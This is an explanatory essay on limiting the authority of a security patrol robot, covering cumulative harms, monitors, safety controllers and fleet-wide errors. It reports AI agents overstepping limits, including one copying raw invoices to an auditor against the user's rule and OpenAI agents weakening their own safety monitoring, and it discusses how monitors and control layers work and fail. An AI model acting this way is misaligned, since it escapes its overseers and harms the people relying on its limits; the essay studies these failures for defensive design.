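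The route check does not account for someone who is physically able to walk past a 200-kilogram machine but too afraid to try. The US free-to-leave test depends on such reactions, and nobody has established how much space a reasonable person needs beside a robot. Trials with volunteers could suggest a distance, but people who are easily frightened by robots may be less likely to volunteer.

### Small acts that add up

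Suppose the operator approves following someone for three minutes, then renews the approval nine times. Each approval is within the rules, but together they let the robot pursue a person around a yard for half an hour. The robot could also move forward a little at a time until the person is in a corner, or play its warning all night to somebody sleeping against the fence.

Applying the formula separately to each act misses this because it counts the same benefit each time. This example assumes that repeating a warning adds to the annoyance but not to the benefit. If the alert is wrong, one warning causes 1 unit of annoyance and five cause 5, so the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. A 17% alert would not justify a fifth warning, so the scheme stops at three.

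The best evidence on this problem comes from software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user allows it to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer remembers what went into the file.

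They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests, 12 each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
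| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. The screens that included the log also took at least twice as long as the short description, which matters for an operator who already has a queue. For a robot, a useful prompt would be something like "I have followed this person for nine minutes, and they are now in the corner by the fence" instead of "Follow for three more minutes?"

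Software can also enforce a limit on a total without anyone having to watch. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that tracked where each file's contents had come from. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The yard needs something simpler, such as a limit of six minutes of following and three messages per encounter, counted across all the robots. The software should compare the robot's position with where it stood when the encounter began. Checking only the last step would repeat the mistake that let authority stay too high in Shihab and colleagues' simulation.

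Limits per person require the robots to recognise the same person again, perhaps over several nights, which would be intrusive tracking. A limit for the whole site, such as 20 minutes a night of following people in total, avoids this because nobody has to know who was followed. However, on a busy night the robots could use up the allowance before a real thief arrives.

These limits catch only the totals that someone anticipated. Haklidir proposes a measure of "scope creep", the share of an agent's current permissions that lie outside what the human originally agreed to. If four of ten permissions are outside, the score is 0.4. But if every step is within the agreement and only the combination is objectionable, the score stays at zero. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly warns that requests between robots and household devices could gradually turn their work to purposes that no one authorised.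 It recommends that devices refer any change in their role back to their users. That should help when a single request openly changes a device's role, but less when the change builds up over many requests.

### A person who is hurt

The threshold calculation considers only whether the person is an intruder. It does not account for someone who has had a stroke beside a trailer. Raising or lowering the intruder threshold would not fix this, because an intruder can have a stroke too, and whether a person needs medical help is a separate question.

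The robot therefore needs a second calculation alongside the first. Let W be 5 for wrongly asking the operator to check on someone's health, and M be 1,000 for leaving an injured person alone. The threshold is then about 0.5%, so the robot should ask if there is a one in 200 chance that the person is injured. For calling an ambulance directly, W might be 100, because the crew could be needed elsewhere, and M might be 5,000, which gives a threshold of about 2%. The operator should normally call the ambulance, but the robot should do it if the signs are strong and no operator answers within a minute.

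When the two calculations conflict, the medical one should take priority. If a person shows any sign of injury, such as a fall, slurred speech or a long silence without movement, the robot should not follow or obstruct them, even if the operator has already approved doing so. It can still light the spot, keep talking and guide the ambulance to the gate. A thief could fake an injury to exploit this rule, but would gain very little because the robot is not allowed to hold anyone anyway.

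Touching an injured person is harder, because Haklidir puts contact with a vulnerable person in the top band, which requires fresh human consent, and an unconscious person cannot give it. Emergency medicine relies on presumed consent in such cases. Haklidir mentions this, but warns that a robot that infers consent may be acting on consent that nobody gave. A patrol robot with no medical equipment has no reason to touch the person, because it could do nothing useful. A hospital or rescue robot would need rules that a doctor had helped to write.

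The main unsolved problem is recognising the injury, as it was for the officer who thought Graham was drunk. A threshold of 0.5% is useful only if the robot can distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 0.05%. If it can't, it will either send the operator a medical query about almost everyone it meets or miss the people the rule is for. On a quiet site with two visitors a night, that many queries may be acceptable.

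### When waiting does the harm

At most points in the scheme, the robot waits if it is unsure. But in a fire, a robot that waits in front of the exit could kill someone. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, human approval of each action is impossible when there is less time than a competent person needs to review it. The designer must then either let the machine act on its own or leave the task unautomated.

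The robot never needs permission to clear an exit, open a gate for people to escape, switch on lights, sound an alarm or call the emergency services. These acts give people more freedom or information, so a mistake usually does limited harm, though the robot must still check for traffic outside before opening a gate. An exception that allowed any act in an emergency would be much more dangerous, because a robot that misread a quarrel as an attack could seize someone and still be within its rules.

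The formula's least comfortable result concerns physical rescue. Suppose a lorry is reversing towards someone who has not noticed, and the robot could push them clear. If we assign a harm of 100 to a needless push, since people may fall, and 10,000 to a preventable death, the threshold for pushing is only a 1% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that this danger arises in one of every 100,000 encounters, and that the robot detects 99% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. About 1% of its alarms would be right, almost exactly the threshold. By this arithmetic, a robot that needlessly pushed about 100 people for each one it saved would do roughly as much harm as it prevented.

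Few people would want to work beside that robot, partly because the values assigned to each harm are invented, and a slightly higher value for a needless push would reverse the answer. Even if the values were precise, some of the objection would remain, because the 100 people who get pushed never agreed to the trade-off. A better detector would help more, since about half of the pushes would be justified if false alarms fell to one in 100,000 encounters.

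Until a manufacturer can show something like that in trials with moving dummies, the yard robot should shout, flash its lights and signal the lorry to stop, but not push. Stopping the lorry is also the better engineering solution, and many vehicles already brake automatically. The drawback is that a warning may come too late for someone whom a push would have saved. A human guard would probably have pushed without working out the probabilities.

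## What keeps an agent within its permissions

The scheme for the warehouse yard forbids the robot to touch anyone. A human guard with the same instruction has reasons to follow it: training has made it a habit, grabbing a stranger may feel wrong, a colleague might object, and the guard could lose the job. A machine's designers need other ways to restrain it. They can make a forbidden act physically impossible, train or instruct the AI model not to attempt it, or have a separate system monitor the model and intervene.

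### Limits that the model cannot exceed

A physical limit works whatever the model outputs. If the patrol robot weighs 200 kilograms, its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed, is 225 joules at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second but only 25 joules at 0.5 metres a second. If its sensors and brakes take a fifth of a second to respond and then slow it by two metres a second every second, it needs 86 centimetres to stop from the higher speed and 16 from the lower. A cap at the lower speed therefore makes the robot much safer, but it also means the robot can't keep up with a person walking at a normal pace.

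Force caps are harder to choose because some parts of the body tolerate much less force than others. A 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, for industrial robots that work next to people, allows a robot to press on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons but on the face with only 65, about the weight of 6.5 litres of water. A bumper at an adult's knee height could hit a toddler in the face, so a robot in a public place needs the lowest limit that applies to anyone it could hit.

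An independent safety controller can enforce such caps. It is a small separate computer between the AI model and the motors, ideally with its own sensors. When the model sends a speed command, the controller checks it against the cap and the distance to the nearest person, then passes it on, reduces the speed or cuts the power. The controller's program can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, which they cannot do with the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google's robots combine both kinds of protection, with a model that reasons about safety before acting and simpler systems underneath it for jobs such as avoiding collisions.

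People can switch these protections off, however. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. A robot's log should therefore record whether its safety controller was working, even if nobody got hurt. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI, similarly proposes grading incidents by their consequences and separately recording the state of the independent safety mechanisms.

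A robot supplied without weapons can also be armed later. Isaacs and colleagues point out that many police robots accept add-on equipment, and Ghost Robotics has demonstrated one with a gun. What counts as a weapon can also be unclear. Axon bought a company that sells a "sound distraction system" for drones, which fires five bursts at 165 decibels. Isaacs and colleagues put a handgun shot at about 140. An owner who wants a lasting limit could buy a robot with no mounting point or spare power supply, and have the safety controller cap its speaker's volume.

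The main weakness of hard limits is that they restrict a robot's movements but not the effects of those movements on people. A slow, gentle, unarmed robot can still confine someone by stopping in a gateway. The controller may even cause this, because it usually responds to a fault by cutting the power, which can leave the robot blocking the way. The controller could reduce the risk by keeping the robot out of a gateway until its exit is clear, which is the rule for drivers at box junctions on British roads.

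### Rules written in ordinary language

A speed limiter cannot capture most of what a guard knows about not hurting people. A guard understands without being told that a sleeping child is not a trespasser, and that a person backing away with raised hands is frightened. Roboticists call safety that depends on this kind of understanding "semantic safety", and the list of rules it involves has no obvious end.

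For a long time, engineers could not program robots with rules written in ordinary language. When asked in 2009 about building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, roboticists objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls this exchange and describes a solution that language models have made possible. Engineers place a "constitution", a set of rules for safe behaviour in ordinary language, at the start of the model's instructions. A reviewer can read the rules, and an owner can change them in minutes.

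A model that can read a rule may still apply it badly. Google DeepMind has built a series of tests for this, called ASIMOV:

| Version | What it tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV (March 2025) | Whether the model's judgements about safety match people's | Revising one constitution automatically raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6% |
| ASIMOV-2.0 (2025) | Whether it understands injuries, respects the limits of a particular robot body and notices danger in video | No leading model of the time violated fewer than 30% of the body's limits |
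| ASIMOV-Agentic (July 2026) | Whether it refuses unsafe actions, knows which tasks are possible and asks a human when unsure | The launch announcement gives no scores |

The score in the first row is the share of safe-or-unsafe judgements on which the model agrees with people (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Even with the revised constitution, the model disagreed with people on almost one judgement in five. The score counts every error equally, so refusing to hand someone a cup lowers it as much as handing a toddler a knife. For a robot that meets strangers, it would be more useful to report needless refusals and unsafe actions separately.

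The 30% figure comes from *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use that is unrelated to the TrustX framework of the same name. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's latest planning model for robots, as the company's safest so far at following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. The model can stop a robot safely if someone comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls the gains on both kinds of test significant.

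ASIMOV-Agentic is the most relevant version for graduated authority, because a robot that asks for help when unsure is using a checkpoint. But *ARC* argues that a good result would still not be enough, because the test does not cover what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. A model could identify shoving people as dangerous and still miss the owner's rule that a robot never stands in the gateway. An owner would need to write test cases from the site's rules, including cases for the delivery driver who arrives early and the person who does not answer.

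*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) surveys the available benchmarks and finds none that measures how long a real robot takes to respond after seeing a hazard. One test has models predict from a video when to step in, but a correct prediction does little good if the robot stops a second too late. The survey also found no benchmark that scores whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions.

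### From good answers to safe movements

A model may also refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports an experiment on seven leading models in simulation. The models refused 73% of harmful requests made as ordinary text. They refused 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18–19% when they directly specified the position of the robot's hand or the angles of its joints.

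*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that language models become worse at refusing when their input includes descriptions of the tools they can use. One plausible explanation is that models learn to refuse mostly from conversations, and a list of joint angles looks nothing like a conversation. A police recruit who knows the rule on neck holds in the classroom may likewise forget it in a struggle, which is why academies rehearse struggles. Robot owners should therefore insist on tests in which the model controls the robot as it will at work. It may also help to have the model state its plan in words and to check the plan before the robot moves.

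Robots that do their jobs well are not necessarily safe either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* summarises simulated tests from *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) in which robots completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a safety rule in 18–28% of attempts. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one rule. These figures may overstate the danger, because the benchmark's limits include both a contact force of 200 newtons, which could hurt someone, and moving a nearby object by five millimetres, which usually would not. In tests on a real robot, researchers who let a leading model steer the robot's hand directly had to stop after it damaged equipment.

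### A second system that watches

Police departments increasingly require officers to step in when a colleague uses excessive force. A monitor can do the same for a machine by checking each action before the motors carry it out. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a reviewer for software agents that can allow an action, refuse it or send it to a human, but cannot rewrite it. The reviewer sends an action to a human when an important detail is missing, when the action would be irreversible and serious, or when the agent has only a second-hand report that someone approved it. It refuses some actions outright, such as tampering with records, and nothing in its memory of earlier events can override these refusals.

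In the yard, someone at the fence might tell the robot that the manager wants the gate blocked. Because this approval is second-hand, the robot should have to hear from the manager through the company's own system before blocking the gate.

A monitor can be an AI model or ordinary code. Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 permission systems they surveyed enforce their rules predictably, either through ordinary code or by asking the user. Ordinary code can reliably check whether a robot is within five metres of someone, but not whether that person looks ill. An AI model can try to judge whether someone looks ill, but determined people can find ways to fool it. None of the 21 systems has a proof that its enforcement works as designed.

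A monitor can also look for harm that builds up over many small acts. OpenAI now uses one that reviews everything an agent has done during a task for signs that it is getting around a limit. This monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A robot would also need battery power to run its monitor, or a data link to one running elsewhere. If the link fails, the robot should limit itself to actions that need no monitor, such as filming from a distance.

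Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. This works only if the layers make different mistakes. Suppose the robot's model proposes a wrongful act once in 1,000 encounters, and a monitor misses one in ten of those acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, one wrongful act gets through in 10,000 encounters. If the monitor runs the same model as the robot, the rate may stay close to one in 1,000.

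Layers can also share a mistake in their rules. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed three safety gates around a robot's planner, the model that decides what to do next. They tested planners on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a physical robot, covering harmful requests, faulty plans, hazards that appear mid-task and dangers the robot has to remember from earlier. The gates made every planner safer and more capable. But the planner and all three gates follow the same safety policy, so if the policy omits the early delivery driver, none of them is likely to protect that driver.

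### Reading a permission too broadly

Some failures begin with a reasonable instruction. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI has also described a more general tendency for a model to take unwanted actions without permission to do what the user asked. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them specifically to retain instructions kept a model within those instructions for longer.

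All this evidence comes from software agents, but robots may misread their permissions too. Language models increasingly plan what robots do, and a night shift is a long task. An instruction such as "keep the yard secure until six" also leaves much more room for interpretation than most requests to change a program, and a robot could make the same kind of mistake by taking it as permission to block the gate. However, a coding agent often has access to the systems that supervise it, because its job involves changing software, while a patrol robot needs no such access. Its owner can put the monitor on a separate computer that the robot's model cannot change. The software cases are therefore strong evidence that a robot may misread its permissions, but weaker evidence that a well-separated monitor would fail to stop it.

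Tomašev and colleagues trace part of the problem to what management theory calls a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that people who accept an authority carry out without thinking about them. Current AI systems have a wide zone, since they generally comply with anything that does not trigger a firm prohibition. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous in context. English law expects something similar of a constable, who cannot justify an arrest merely by pointing to a superior's order.

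If the robot asked too many questions, they would again queue up for the operator, so it also needs a default. An instruction should authorise a more intrusive act only if it names that act. "Keep the yard secure" would then permit watching, speaking and calling for help, and the owner would have to name any other action.

### Do people obey robots?

The milder tiers in the yard rely on speech, which works only if people do what the robot asks. Experiments suggest that many do, sometimes when they shouldn't.

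In a 2016 study at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room, in some cases after going to the wrong room first. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they came in.

People were less obedient when the task was merely boring. Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to rename files by hand for up to 80 minutes and urged them on when they wanted to stop. When a human gave the orders, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot did.

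A robot's apparent purpose also affects whether people give it access. In a 2017 study by Serena Booth and colleagues, a robot outside a locked student residence asked passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot posed as a food-delivery machine, 16 of 21 people let it in.

These studies suggest that honest people may follow a robot's orders even when the orders are wrong, especially in an emergency or when the robot seems to have a proper job to do. They don't show how many thieves would leave a yard because a robot told them to. The studies were small, and none of the participants was trespassing. The people in the smoke may also have assumed the university would not let its robot put them in danger.

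This makes speech more powerful than its place among the mildest tiers implies. If the robot's speaker plays "stay where you are", a cautious delivery driver may wait for half an hour even though the gate is open. In a US police encounter, an order like that would count heavily towards a finding that officers had stopped the person. The scheme's second tier should therefore let the robot ask people to leave, but the scheme should treat any order to stay as obstruction.

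Some people will hear the message without understanding it, because they are drunk or frightened or do not know the language. An owner can test this before the robot starts work. Volunteers with different languages and levels of hearing could listen to the recording in a yard on a windy night, then tell a researcher what they were being asked to do. If a fifth of them get it wrong, the robot will regularly encounter people who seem to be ignoring it but have not understood.

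### People who test the machine

Other people will understand but still see what they can get away with. Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) studied a robot in a Japanese shopping centre where children repeatedly blocked its way, ignored its polite requests to move and sometimes hit it. The researchers then programmed the robot to predict when children were likely to do this and move towards adults. This is a good model for a patrol robot, which should leave and call someone if it is kicked or has a bottle thrown at it, just as it should if there is gunfire.

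A robot's safe behaviour can become a weakness. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A few years earlier, someone in the same city had thrown a tarpaulin over a Knightscope patrol robot. The cars were right to stop when something covered part of their view, because driving on would endanger people. It is better to accept that anyone can stop a robot, and to make sure that a stopped robot reports its position and that somebody comes to check on it.

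People also lie to human guards, using borrowed uniforms and invented appointments, but a guard who is fooled may warn the guards on the next shift. A trick that works on one robot will probably work on every robot with the same software until the maker changes that software, and people can share a video of the trick much faster than the maker can test a fix.

A sign at the gate could explain that the robot films, speaks and calls a guard, and that nobody has to stay. Honest visitors would then know what to expect, and a frightened driver would know that it is all right to leave. Thieves would learn little from the sign, and they would soon work out the robot's rules by experiment even if the owner kept them secret.

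### Orders from the police

A robot also has to recognise when somebody else has authority over it. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo did not reliably do this when it tried to get past a police roadblock. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, holding back freeway traffic while colleagues cleared debris. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers moved their cars to close the gap. The officers had no contact with the company before or afterwards, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

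Even without a sign, most human drivers would have understood the patrol cars as an order to wait and stayed put until the officers moved on. A car that treats them only as slow vehicles with a gap between them misses the order, even if it identifies every object correctly. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones before it may return to the state's freeways.

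California has also created an electronic way to give such orders. Emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of a restricted area, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars break the restriction may lose some or all of its permit, Sierra Daily News reports. A message through an official channel is much harder to fake than a uniform, and it can reach the whole fleet at once. But it suits a large fire better than a traffic break that officers set up on the spot, because a car going 65 miles per hour travels more than two miles in two minutes.

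A patrol robot on private land needs a rule for handling police orders, because officers may arrive while it is following someone. It cannot reliably tell an officer from a person in a convincing costume. The simplest solution is to make its response depend on the type of order. If anyone who looks like an officer tells the robot to stop, back away or let someone pass, it should obey and notify the operator. If the same person tells it to follow somebody or block the gate, it should do nothing until the operator has confirmed who is asking. An impostor could then send the robot away, but could not turn it against anyone.

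### When a whole fleet is wrong

Copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. The day before the traffic break, three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Police officers can also err together, for instance when a department teaches all its recruits the wrong rule, but some will ignore the training or notice that something looks odd.

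Suppose that 1,000 patrol robots encounter the same unusual situation on one night, such as a new style of delivery uniform, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly treating the driver as an intruder. On average ten robots make the mistake, however their errors are related. What changes is how far a particular night can differ from that average. If n is the number of robots, p the chance of error and ρ the correlation between any two robots' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the variance is:

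n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

| Correlation | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

If the robots' errors are uncorrelated, the nightly total will nearly always be below 20. If they are perfectly correlated, 99 nights out of 100 have no errors, and on the other night all 1,000 robots make one. Real fleets fall in between, since each robot sees a different yard in different light. But even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation of the total about ten times as large as for independent guards.

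A good average record therefore gives limited reassurance. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from such figures because the software and vehicles keep changing. A safe record under earlier versions cannot rule out an error introduced by a recent update.

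Engineers can reduce the correlation between failures. They can install an update on a tenth of the fleet and wait before updating the rest, which works if the rare situation that triggers a failure occurs during the wait. They can also use a different company's model for the monitor, although models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

The owner or maker can also watch for many robots making the same request at once. When one guard asks to detain somebody, the request is probably about that person, but if robots at 40 unrelated sites ask to block a gate within ten minutes of each other, a software fault is the likelier explanation. The maker should then withdraw that permission from all of them until a human has looked at several of the videos. Occasionally the requests will have a real cause, such as a power cut that brings out thieves across a city, and the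 robots will be limited to filming and calling for help when their owners most want them to do more.
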